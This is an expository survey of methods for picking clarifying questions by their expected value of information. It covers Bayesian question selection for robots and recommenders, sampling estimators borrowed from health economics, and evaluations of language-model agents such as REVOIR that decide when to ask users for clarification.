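In a test of the greedy method, a robot crossed a grid scattered with rocks. Each candidate reward function rewarded the robot for collecting a different group of rocks and penalized it for collecting any others. With 10 candidate reward functions and questions about two policies, the greedy method found questions nearly as good as the optimal one in much less time. Its questions were always better than the best of 10 randomly generated ones. When one reward function gave 5 for each of its rocks and the rest gave 1, they were also better than the best of 50, because random generation seldom produced a policy that collected the valuable rocks.

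### From policies to short trajectories

Zhang and colleagues then look for a question that people can answer more easily and whose answer predicts the answer to the policy question. Their robot shows the user k short *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions) that all begin in the same state, and asks which is most like what the user would do. As in DEER, the robot picks the starting state that is expected to leave the least uncertainty about the answer to the policy question.

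For each policy in the question, the robot shows a trajectory it would follow for one candidate reward function. It doesn't take the trajectories from the policies themselves, because each policy may be a compromise between several reward functions and look unlike anything a real user would want.

They compared this with two heuristics that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed in 2012. *Expected belief change* picks the starting state where the answer is expected to change the candidates' probabilities most. *Query by disagreement* picks the starting state from which the best policies for different candidates diverge most. Neither accounts for how much the differences matter to the user. In the travel example, expected belief change would favor the question about seats, which scores 1, against 0.64 for the noon question.

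The comparison used four-step trajectories and 40 random arrangements of rocks for each setting:

| Choices in the question | Candidate reward functions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 or 10 | Projection from the policy question beat both heuristics, by more when some candidates had higher stakes |
| 4 | 5 | The advantage shrank |
| 8 | 10 | The advantage shrank, and all trajectory questions fell further behind the policy question |

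A question with eight choices can separate most of ten candidates no matter how the robot picks it, so picking carefully helps less. It is also hard to find eight trajectories from one starting point that reveal as much as eight complete policies.

Similar limits apply if the robot can ask repeatedly. The projection method still did best with a few questions. With more, choosing questions by expected belief change worked well because each answer ruled out about half of the remaining candidate reward functions. With nearly as many questions as candidates, every method except asking random questions found the true reward function. The heuristics were also faster, but only by a few seconds.

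The last test was a driving task with five kinds of user. Some wanted to avoid other cars, with or without a favorite lane, one wanted to hit them, and another wanted to change lanes just before a collision. When questions had two choices, the projected question was worth as much as the policy question and more than the one chosen by expected belief change. With more choices, expected belief change did as well as the projected question. Query by disagreement tended to compare driving in the far left lane with driving in the far right lane. Those trajectories are the furthest apart, but comparing them doesn't reveal whether the user wants to hit other cars.

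All these results assume that users answer correctly and that the robot knows how users choose between trajectories. The guarantee also covers only the policy question the robot starts from, not the trajectory question it asks.

### Asking until one decision suits every remaining model

The methods so far choose one question at a time, so they can miss questions that are valuable only in combination. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) avoids this by changing the goal. The agent tries to ask as few questions as it can before some decision is good enough under every model that is still possible.

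Each decision has a *region*, the set of models under which it is good enough. If a group of models doesn't fit inside any one region, the agent can't stop while all its models remain possible. The Hyperedge Cutting algorithm lists the groups of a certain size that don't fit, and gives each a weight by multiplying the probabilities of its members. An answer that rules out any member of a group removes, or "cuts", the group. The agent asks the question expected to cut the most weight, and stops when no groups are left.

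This method finds the right questions in the taxi example, where neither answer is useful without the other. Ordering one taxi suits two of the four models, and ordering two suits the other two, so the weight between these sets is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Learning one destination leaves one model in each set, which reduces the weight to 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The first question therefore cuts three quarters of the weight, although its EVOI is zero, and the second cuts the rest.

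When regions overlap, checking pairs of models may not be enough. Suppose there are three models, and for any two of them some decision suits both, but no decision suits all three. Checking pairs would reveal no conflict, yet the agent isn't ready to decide, so the algorithm has to consider groups of three. In general, groups need at most one more member than the largest number of decisions that suit any one model.

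Unlike EVOI, the cut weight has diminishing returns, meaning that the expected benefit of a question never increases as other answers come in. Javdani and colleagues use this to prove that the expected number of questions is at most (g · ln(1/p) + 1) times the minimum, where g is the group size and p is the probability of the least likely model.

They tested the algorithm on a film recommender with 1,682 films, which they sorted into overlapping groups of similar films. One film was the user's hidden target. Each question asked which of two films was closer to it, and the system stopped when all the films still possible shared a group. The average number of questions was:

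| Method | 8 groups, each film in 2 | 12 groups, each film in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperedge Cutting | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Method for groups that don't overlap | 8 | 6.4 |
| Binary search for the exact film | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| One-step EVOI | 10.3 | 8.8 |

If all the films are equally likely, the guarantee allows up to 23 times the minimum number of questions in the first test and up to 38 times in the second. It rules out extremely poor performance, but is too loose to predict results like these.

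One-step EVOI did about as well as Hyperedge Cutting when a robot had to find and push a button by touch. Two or three touches were usually enough to locate the button, so there was little to gain from looking more than one step ahead.

### A faster version for overlapping decisions

Hyperedge Cutting takes exponentially more computation as the groups get larger. With 12 groups of films, choosing questions took 0.026 seconds when each film was in one group, 2.5 seconds when it was in three and up to two minutes when it was in four. Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015) report in *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information* that when each film was in five groups, Hyperedge Cutting failed to choose a question within an hour.

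Their alternative, DIRECT, needs only pairs. For each decision, it puts all the models that the decision suits in one block and sorts the rest by which other decisions suit them. It then links every pair of models in different blocks. When an answer has cut all these links, the remaining models are in a single block, so they share a good decision. The agent needs to finish this for only one decision. If fᵢ is the fraction of the link weight it has cut for decision i, it measures its progress by

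f = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) ... (1 − fₘ)

which reaches 1 as soon as any of the fractions does.

DIRECT's expected number of questions is at most 2r · ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where r is the number of separate sets of links. Decisions whose regions don't overlap can share a set, so r can be much smaller than the number of decisions. In the film test with four groups for each film, r is at least 4, so the bound is at least 60 times the minimum, compared with 38 for Hyperedge Cutting. In practice, DIRECT needed fewer questions than every method except Hyperedge Cutting, and it was much faster to compute.

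Chen and colleagues also applied DIRECT to two problems outside computing. In the first, conservation managers had to choose among seven strategies for protecting whooping cranes, given eight possible causes of breeding failure. DIRECT and Hyperedge Cutting needed similar numbers of tests, far fewer than one-step EVOI. In the second, an experimenter offered people pairs of lotteries to find out which of six economic theories best described their choices. DIRECT outperformed the other methods on this problem.

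Hyperedge Cutting assumes that each model determines the answer to every question. DIRECT can handle wrong answers by treating every possible set of answers as a separate model, but there may be far too many sets to list. For the cranes, Chen and colleagues allowed at most one wrong answer in each set, which kept the number of cases to 37.

Both methods require working out in advance which decisions suit which models. That can take a planning run for each model and, if the decision is a policy, a list of policies to consider. After that, choosing questions takes no further planning.

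Unlike EVOI, the new goal also requires what minimax regret does, that the final decision be nearly the best for every model that remains possible, however unlikely. If the travel assistant accepted only bookings within 3 of the best, it would have to ask about the deadline even if hardly any users had one and the interruption did more harm than the answer could prevent. Chen and colleagues chose this goal because costs and benefits often have no common unit, for example in medical testing. But with this goal, an assistant that can put both on one scale can no longer stop when another question isn't worth the trouble.

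The table compares the methods, with k for the number of answers to a question and the other symbols as above:

| Method | Planning | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid filter | k runs for each shortlisted question, one for the prior, and one per reward function in advance | None | The cheap score lets a good question through |
| DEER | One search for the ideal question; none for the questions it can ask | Loses at most (1 − e^(−h)) of the range of values | An available question predicts the answer to the ideal one |
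| Policy question | One ordinary run and k − 1 mixed-integer programs | A fixed share of the best total value; none after projection to trajectories | Only rewards are uncertain, with few candidates; correct answers |
| Hyperedge Cutting | Up to one run per model, in advance | At most g · ln(1/p) + 1 times the fewest questions on average | Each model fixes every answer; few good decisions per model |
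| DIRECT | Up to one run per model, in advance | At most 2r · ln(1/p) + 1 times the fewest questions on average | A manageable number of possible sets of answers |

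## How accurately can the value be estimated by sampling, and how much effort is that worth?

An agent can average exactly over answers and models only when there are few of each. A user who replies in free text can give any number of answers, and a housing program has a continuous range of possible weights. Such an agent has to estimate the value of a question from random draws. The standard procedure, *nested sampling*, has four steps:

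1. Draw a model from the current belief, then draw an answer that a user who fits the model might give.
2. Update the belief on that answer and draw M models from the posterior.
3. Average the value of each decision over those M models, and keep the highest average.
4. Do this for N answers, average the results, and subtract the value of deciding without asking.

### Why the estimate is usually too high

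Step 3 introduces a systematic error. Each decision's average is partly luck, and the agent keeps the highest average, so it tends to keep a lucky one. Suppose two decisions are equally good, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate then exceeds the true value by 0.56 on average. With ten equally good decisions, the excess is 1.54.

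This can make a worthless question look valuable. The question about window seats, for example, has an EVOI of zero. But if the travel assistant draws only one model after each answer, it picks the best ticket for that model, as if it knew the user's deadline. Its estimate then averages 1.2, the expected value of perfect information, whatever the question. The table gives the average estimate for the seat question when the assistant draws more models, assuming it knows the exact value of deciding without asking.

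| Models drawn per answer | Average estimate if the probability of an early deadline is 0.2 | Average estimate if it is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.43 |
| 100 | Below 0.001 | 0.19 |

The true value is zero in every row. The error soon disappears with more draws at 0.2, where the train is clearly the better booking. At 0.4, where the train and the flight are equally good, the assistant needs about four times as many draws to halve the error.

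If the agent also uses sampling to estimate the value of deciding without asking, it will tend to overestimate that value too. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods*, note that the total error can then be positive or negative. Using the same draws for both values reduces the random error, as Strong, Oakley and colleagues (2015) point out in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information*. But an estimate from shared draws can never be negative, so any error for a worthless question is an overestimate.

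One check is to choose the decision with one set of draws and estimate its value with another. The second set played no part in the choice, so luck no longer inflates the estimate. If anything, this estimate of the value after asking is too low on average, because the agent sometimes chooses the wrong decision. On average, the true value therefore lies between this estimate and the one that uses the same draws for both steps.

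*Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) constructs estimators whose errors average out to zero. But an agent that uses them to pick the highest-scoring of many questions will still tend to overestimate that question's value. If 500 questions are equally valuable and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 3 too high on average. The agent should therefore re-estimate the chosen question's value with new samples before deciding whether the question is worth asking.

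### How many draws does it take?

The random error falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of answers, so N must grow as 1/ε² to bring the typical error down to ε. The systematic error usually falls as 1/M, so M must grow as 1/ε. The total number of draws, N × M, therefore grows as 1/ε³. In the worst case, the systematic error falls only as 1/√M, and the total grows as 1/ε⁴ (Giles and Goda, 2017, *Decision-making under uncertainty*).

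Chen, Naslidnyk and Briol (2025), in *Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature*, compare this with newer methods. The last column leaves out constant factors, so it gives only the order of magnitude:

| Method | Growth in draws | Draws for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Nested sampling | 1/ε³ to 1/ε⁴ | 1 million to 100 million |
| Nested sampling with evenly spread points | 1/ε^2.5 | 100,000 |
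| Multilevel sampling | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Kernel quadrature | Depends on smoothness and the number of uncertain quantities | Hundreds or thousands in good cases |

Kernel quadrature weights the sampled values to exploit the smoothness of the function it averages. The proof of its speed doesn't cover EVOI, because the value of the best decision has a kink wherever the best decision changes. Kernel quadrature still did better than nested and multilevel sampling on a medical decision with 19 uncertain quantities. But in an artificial test, its advantage over nested sampling shrank as Chen and colleagues added more quantities.

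An agent that asks yes-or-no questions avoids the steepest of these rates. It can consider both answers and sample only the models, so even plain sampling needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². The steeper rates matter for questions with too many possible answers to list, including long forms.

### Corrections instead of larger samples

Much of the work on these methods comes from health economics, where the same quantity is used to estimate the value of clinical studies. Asking a question corresponds to running a study, the answer is the study's data, and the decision is which treatment to fund. Even there, nested sampling can take too long. Strong and colleagues cite two analyses that would have taken 7.5 and 37.5 days.

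*Multilevel Monte Carlo* starts with a crude estimate based on very few models per answer, then adds a series of corrections. Each correction estimates how much the result would change if the number of models per answer doubled. For each sampled answer, the program:

1. draws a set of models and splits it in half
2. finds the highest average value of any decision in the full set and in each half
3. subtracts the mean of the two halves' results from the full set's result

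If the same decision is best all three times, the correction is exactly zero. With many models per answer, the correction is nearly always zero unless the answer leaves two decisions almost equally good. The program therefore needs only a few samples of the corrections that use the most models and does most of its work at the crude levels. Giles and Goda prove that the total work grows as 1/ε² if near-ties are rare enough and the gap between the decisions' values grows quickly enough away from a tie. Under weaker assumptions, the total work grows slightly faster.

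*Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (Hironaka, Giles and colleagues, 2019) used the method to estimate the value of three hypothetical studies that could inform a choice among three treatments. The value per patient was multiplied by 21,519, the number of future patients after discounting.

| Study | Value per patient | Total value | Cost of study | Reduction in computation |
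|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects in 100 patients | $25 | $0.54 million | $0.075 million | 52 times |
| Small randomized trial | $1,031 | $22.2 million | $0.4 million | 35 times |
| Large randomized trial | $1,787 | $38.5 million | $4.2 million | 118 times |

All three studies were worth more than they cost, and the large trial had the highest net value. The last column compares multilevel with nested sampling for an error of $0.50 per patient. Multilevel sampling would save less if the program could tolerate a larger error.

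### Regression on simulated answers

Strong and colleagues use regression instead of drawing from the posterior. Their program repeatedly draws a model and an answer, and records the value of each decision under that model. This value equals the decision's expected value given the answer, plus an error that averages to zero, so regressing the recorded values on the answers estimates that expected value. The program then takes the highest estimate across decisions for each sampled answer and averages these.

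For a question with only a few answers, the regression is equivalent to grouping users by their answer. Out of 1,000 simulated users, the travel assistant would expect about 340 to say that the trip is for a meeting, including 180 with an early deadline. The train is worth 4.7 on average to these 340, so the flight is better for them. The train is worth 9.7 on average to the other 660. This gives an EVOI of 0.44, the same as the exact calculation. To value another question, the assistant only has to simulate new answers from the same users, because it has already valued both tickets for each of them.

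*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* (2025) used this approach to value 24 trial designs, with 3,000 simulated outcomes for each. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo* (2017) presents a method that keeps nested sampling but needs far fewer nested simulations.

Li, Jalal and Heath (2025), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation*, tested regression on the narrower task of estimating how many observations a prior is worth. This number is used in a faster approximation of a study's value. In seven test cases, regression gave similar results to repeated sampling from the posterior. Regression took about 0.01 minutes in six cases and 3.5 minutes in the other, while repeated sampling took between 3 and 285 minutes.

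Regression can also be confidently wrong. Fang and colleagues compared the methods on a simplified model of treatments for depression. They gave the sampling methods 50,000 draws and regression 7,500, which took about the same time. The reference values come from much longer runs:

| What research would reveal | Reference value | Nested sampling | Evenly spread points | Multilevel | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
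| Chances of recovery and relapse | 275 | 274 | 281 | 275 | 322 |
| Costs and quality of life | 287 | 287 | 287 | 285 | 557 |
| Effects of cognitive behavioral therapy | 7 | 30 | 45 | 22 | 12 |
| Effects of antidepressants | 1 | 0.3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Gaussian process regression, which fits a flexible surface through the data, overestimated the value of learning about costs and quality of life by a factor of nearly two, with a reported standard error of less than 1. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a current software package uses this method by default when a study concerns five or more uncertain quantities. A diagnostic plot showed a poor fit for a related method that made a similar error, so analysts have some chance of catching the problem.

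Sampling did worst on the therapy question, where nested sampling's estimate was about four times the true value. Reducing the error to 0.5 took 787 million draws with nested sampling, 110 million with multilevel sampling and 8 million with evenly spread points. But for the two most valuable kinds of research, multilevel sampling needed more draws than nested sampling. Fang and colleagues tested only two medical models and caution against general recommendations.

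### The planning runs that remain

Health economists usually choose among a few treatments, so finding the best one after each sampled answer takes almost no time. With all these methods, an agent that has to search for its decision still needs a full planning run for every distinct sampled answer.

Multilevel sampling needs fewer models per answer than nested sampling, but the number of answers stays at the same order of magnitude. Ignoring constant factors, both methods need about 10,000 sampled answers for an error of 0.01. At one 30-second planning run per answer, that takes three and a half days for one question. Spreading the sampled answers evenly can also reduce the number of planning runs. Fang and colleagues estimate that the number of answers then grows only as about 1/ε, where ε is the error, which would mean 100 runs, or 50 minutes.

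Regression avoids a separate search only if the agent can list its decisions and fit a curve for each. An agent with too many policies to list could fit the rewards instead, provided it is unsure only about rewards. It would then know the average rewards after each answer without sampling from the posterior, but would still have to plan with them.

### When is a better estimate worth computing?

A more accurate estimate helps only if it could change which question the agent asks, or whether it asks at all. In the three-study example, the large trial was worth about $579 more per patient than the small one after costs, so an error of $50 would almost certainly not have changed the choice. If computation grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error, allowing an error of $50 instead of $0.50 would take a ten-thousandth of the computation.

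Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated the choice of what to compute as a decision problem in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's eventual choice minus the cost of the time the computation takes. This is the same calculation as EVOI minus the cost of asking, with a computation in place of the question.

Suppose an interruption does 1 unit of harm and the travel assistant estimates that a question is worth 1.1, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 0.5. Learning the exact value would improve its decision about whether to ask by 0.15 on average. If the delay from further sampling would do 0.2 units of harm, the assistant should therefore ask at once. If the estimate were 5, further sampling would be practically worthless, because the assistant would ask anyway.

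The same reasoning applies within an estimate. Hironaka and colleagues propose, as future work, drawing fewer models after answers that make one decision clearly better than the others. More draws there would rarely change which decision looks best.

Calculating the value of a computation also takes time. The agent would first have to work out whether that calculation was worthwhile, then whether working that out was worthwhile, and so on. Russell and Wefald cut off this regress with simplifying assumptions. The agent considers one computation at a time, as if it will make its choice immediately afterwards. It also assumes that a computation about one option doesn't change its estimates of the others.

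A computation can then matter only by raising another option above the current best or by lowering the current best below the runner-up. In many cases a short formula gives the expected gain, and the agent ignores the time the formula takes. Using a short formula limits how much time the agent can waste deciding what to compute, but it doesn't prove that the agent is using its time well.

These assumptions have the same weakness as one-step choice of questions, since several computations can be worthwhile together even when none is worthwhile alone. Tolpin and Shimony relax them with a "blinkered" rule for choosing measurements. For each item, the agent finds the number of repeated measurements with the highest net value. It then measures the most promising item once and reconsiders. When values are normally distributed, the extra computation grows at most in proportion to the number of measurements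 the agent can still make.

### Re-estimating only what could change the choice

Each answer can change the value of the remaining questions, so an agent that chooses questions one at a time normally re-estimates all the remaining values after each answer. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, propose storing the old estimates and updating one only when the update is likely to be worth the computation. They describe the method for measurements, but it could work for questions too.

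After each measurement, the program treats every stored value as slightly less certain by adding a small amount to its variance. It learns how much to add from how far earlier estimates moved when it updated them. The expected net gain from updating a stored value is

W = s · φ(d/s) − d · Φ(−d/s) − c

Here s is the standard deviation of the stored value, d is the gap between it and the best competing value, c is the cost of the computation, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. The program updates the value with the highest W, sets its uncertainty to zero, and repeats until no W is positive. It then updates the value of the leading measurement once more before deciding whether to make it.

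If s is 1, the expected gain before subtracting c is 0.40 when a measurement's value equals its best rival's, 0.083 when the gap is 1, and 0.008 when the gap is 2. With c at 0.05, the program would update only values within about 1.25 of their best rival's. It still has to calculate W for every measurement, but this is much quicker than estimating their values again.

Tolpin and Shimony tested the method on two problems, averaging 100 runs of each experiment. In one, the program looked for a high point on a bumpy mathematical surface, using noisy measurements. In the other, it looked for good settings for a classifier, and each measurement was a trial of one combination. They report significantly less computing time and only a slight loss of reward on both problems, but give no percentages. Even when the program updated only a small fraction of the values at each step, it did better than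 one that made the same number of measurements at random. Computing time fell with the logarithm of c, so each tenfold increase in c saved about the same amount of time.

The savings could be large for an agent that needs a planning run for every answer. For the business tour with 500 possible questions, re-estimating the value of every question takes nearly 17 hours after each reply. If only 20 questions had estimated values close enough to the highest to need updating, this would take 40 minutes.

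The method works best when values change gradually. In the taxi example, asking where the colleague is going is worth nothing until the assistant knows the user's destination, and then it is worth 5. If the user volunteered their destination, an assistant that had learned to expect small changes could keep using the stored value of zero and never ask about the colleague.

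## How well do language-model agents choose questions by their value?

To compute EVOI, an agent built on a language model needs a list of models with probabilities and a value for every possible decision. A person who types a request into a chatbot doesn't supply these, so the agent has to produce them itself. It can prompt the language model for each part of the EVOI formula, and several research groups tested such agents in 2026. Other groups measured how well language models choose questions without the formula.

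### Replacing the formula with prompts

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built the whole calculation out of prompts and called the resulting system REVOIR. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. At each turn, REVOIR uses the language model to:

1. list five intents the user might have, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake
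2. score each intent from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation
3. draft five clarifying questions
4. play a user with each intent and answer each question
5. update the intents and scores after each simulated answer, write the reply it would then give, and score that reply against every intent

REVOIR uses the intents in place of the models ω in the formula, and their scores, scaled to add up to one, in place of the belief. For each question, it averages the scores of the replies and subtracts a penalty for long messages. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is higher than the value of replying at once.

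Dong and colleagues use a similar procedure, but most of their tasks start from a fixed list of possibilities, such as 100 animals or 15 diseases. Their agent asks only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so it can go through every possible answer. For each one, it prompts the language model for a new set of probabilities.

The two groups use "value of information" differently. Dong and colleagues subtract the value of acting now, as in the definition of EVOI. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the term for the expected reward after the answer, without this subtraction. By their definition, a truthful answer to the travel assistant's noon question has a value of 9.2 instead of 1.2. Both definitions lead to the same choice between asking and acting, because REVOIR compares this figure with the value of acting.

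### What the shortcuts change

An agent that considers five questions and simulates four answers to each needs 20 belief updates per turn, and a search for the best action after each update. REVOIR needs 25 updates because it simulates one answer per intent for each of its five questions.

When Dong and colleagues' agent has to recommend one of three flights, it can easily compare all three. In REVOIR's question-answering tests, the language model wrote a single reply based on the updated intents instead of running a planner, and did not compare that reply with alternatives.

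EVOI can't be negative if the agent always finds the best decision, but a language model that writes one reply may miss it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a weaker result for such models. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and each draft has at least an 80 per cent chance of scoring within 0.05 of the best possible reply. A single draft then falls short of the best by at most 0.24 on average, and the best of three drafts by at most 0.06. Asking is guaranteed to help only when the answer would raise the best achievable score by more than this shortfall.

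Scoring how well an intent fits the conversation also differs from Bayes' rule. A request to book a trip fits an early deadline and a late one equally well. If the travel assistant gave both intents a 10, it would put the probability of an early deadline at 0.5 instead of 0.2, and would book the flight. The scores give the right probabilities only if they also reflect how common each intent is.

Prompting a language model for new probabilities after each simulated answer can make a useless question look valuable, because the new probabilities may not average out to the old ones. Suppose the model became more confident after any answer to the question about window seats, and lowered the probability of an early deadline from 0.2 to 0.1. The train would then appear to be worth 9 instead of 8, so the question would appear to be worth 1, even though the assistant would book the same train whatever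 the answer.

These calculations also increase the number of tokens (words or parts of words) used in each conversation. With the small language model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per conversation, while ReAct, a standard agent that writes a short thought before each action, used 2,600. REVOIR's lower figure leaves only about 140 tokens for each simulated answer, including the update, the reply and the scores, so the counts probably leave out part of the simulation.

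*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains the language model in advance on the results of this kind of computation, so that it doesn't have to be repeated at every turn. However, the skill did not transfer to a task that the researchers left out of the training.

### Comparison with simpler rules

Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, predicting which of three flights a user would choose, and shopping online from a vague request. They compared their EVOI agent with agents that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, decided for themselves when to stop, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. They tried several question counts and confidence thresholds in each setting and kept the best, while the EVOI agent needed no tuning.

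The EVOI agent was counted as matching or beating the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, though it scored slightly lower in some of the matches. In the guessing games with GPT-4.1, for example, it scored 14.14 with a penalty of 0.01 per question, against 14.40 for an agent that asked a fixed number of questions. Its clearest advantage was on flights, where it averaged 1.5 questions and earned the same reward as the fixed-number agent did with four.

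The results for Gemini-2.5-Flash on the animal and medical games show how performance changed with the cost of a question:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Score of best alternative | Score of EVOI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90 per cent confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90 per cent confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50 per cent confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
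| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

At the highest cost, the EVOI agent did worse than one that never asked, so it must have asked questions that weren't worth their cost.

The stakes are higher in the medical game, where a correct diagnosis scores 10, than in the animal game, where a correct animal scores 1. In one medical example, an agent with a 90 per cent threshold stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the EVOI agent continued to the thirteenth and got it right. In the paired animal example, the EVOI agent stopped after about eight questions with the correct animal, while the threshold agent continued to the seventeenth.

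The EVOI agent's success in the animal game seems to have depended on overestimating the value of its questions. If 100 animals are equally likely, a guess is right 1 per cent of the time. A yes-or-no question raises this to 2 per cent on average, however it divides the animals, so its EVOI is 0.01. When questions cost 0.05, an agent with accurate beliefs that looks only one question ahead should guess at once. GPT-4.1 instead asked 11.5 questions on average and guessed correctly in 74 per cent of games, a far better result even after subtracting the cost of the questions. In one example game, the EVOI estimate shown at the first question was 0.26. Such inflated estimates seem to have made up for looking only one question ahead, and they may also explain the agent's losses when questions were expensive.

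Accurate probabilities are harder to get in some fields than in others. Dong and colleagues found that the language models' confidence was reasonably reliable for animals but less so for medical diagnosis.

### Comparison with information gain

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with REIGN, a version of the same system that chooses questions by information gain. Both answered ambiguous factual questions for a simulated user, and a second language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The user had a word budget, which set how much they would read and write per message before the system counted it as a cost. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

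| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REIGN, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| REIGN, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Majority vote among 20 ReAct samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| ReAct with the correct answer supplied | 0 | 0.619 |

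REVOIR did better than REIGN at every word budget, but by no more than 0.03. They differed more in how many questions they asked. REIGN kept asking as long as its uncertainty fell, even when the answers no longer improved its replies. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and a method that asked until its uncertainty was low enough were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

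On the small model, REVOIR scored only slightly higher than plain ReAct, 0.544 to 0.541, with about four questions. The majority vote did better than both but used 74,000 tokens per conversation.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering immediately sometimes did better than every method that asked questions. When asked about Santa, for example, the model listed the actors from four versions of the film. The grading didn't penalize extra material, so a long list could satisfy almost any intent. An agent doesn't need to ask a question if one reply can cover every likely intent and the user doesn't mind reading it. This doesn't work when the agent must choose a single action, such as which of two tickets to book.

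### Household tasks

REVOIR's largest gains came in a simulated kitchen, where an agent had to prepare meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B. REVOIR asked its questions before making a plan, and the penalty for each question was only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference scored 1.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
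|---|---|
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56 to 59 per cent |
| REVOIR without examples | 50 to 52 per cent |
| Always ask | About 50 per cent |
| Language model trained to ask in this task | About 44 per cent |

The two ends of each range are for users who did not appear in the examples and users who did. With examples, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the trained model. Without them, it did almost as well as the agent that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. REVOIR beat the trained model even without examples, but adding them raised its score by about seven percentage points, so part of its lead came from knowing what users tend to want.

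### When users can correct a mistake

An agent may learn as much from proposing something as from asking. Suppose the travel assistant proposes the train before buying a ticket, and users who need to arrive early reject it. Four users in five accept the train, which is worth 10 to them, and the fifth gets the flight, worth 6. The average value is 9.2, the same as after the noon question, but only one user in five has to explain anything.

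REVOIR includes such corrections in the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely intent, so it expects more corrections when it is less certain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by letting the simulated user reject an answer and clarify the request:

| Method with Llama-3.1-8B | Questions when answers are final | Questions plus corrections when users can correct |
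|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| REIGN, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| REIGN, largest word budget | 9.1 | 10.2 |

REVOIR asked fewer questions than REIGN at every budget, and needed less total input at every budget except the smallest. REIGN scores questions by how informative they are, and a correction doesn't make a question less informative, so its score gave no reason to ask fewer. REIGN's best answers scored slightly higher than REVOIR's, at 0.577 against 0.569, but required nearly twice as many clarifications.

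### Does more reasoning lead to better questions?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. At every level above "low", the agent asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers improved only a little and not consistently. The researchers suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of considering whether to ask.

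*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for agents that search for information about ambiguous names and topics. Raising the reasoning effort of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro from medium to high increased its overall score from 45.7 to 54.0 per cent, with the largest gains on measures of how it handled ambiguity, but its accuracy stayed below 45 per cent. The paper's benchmark tests for ambiguity repeatedly during a search, which may give extra reasoning more chances to help.

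Reasoning isn't necessary for good performance, though. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which scores the whole conversation and penalizes questions. In the same comparison, a model with high accuracy could still be poor at deciding when to ask.

### Do models ask about the facts that matter?

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models look for useful facts when nobody gives them a formula. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. The agent has incomplete or outdated records and a program that solves optimization problems. An operator knows what the records leave out but answers only questions about specific things, so the agent can't learn everything at once by asking "Any other constraints?"

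In one task, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only vehicle 1's deadline changes the best plan. Tang and colleagues call vehicle 2's deadline a "twin" because it resembles the other but doesn't affect the plan. An agent that asks about everything will discover both deadlines, but one that works out which deadlines constrain its plan should ask about vehicle 1.

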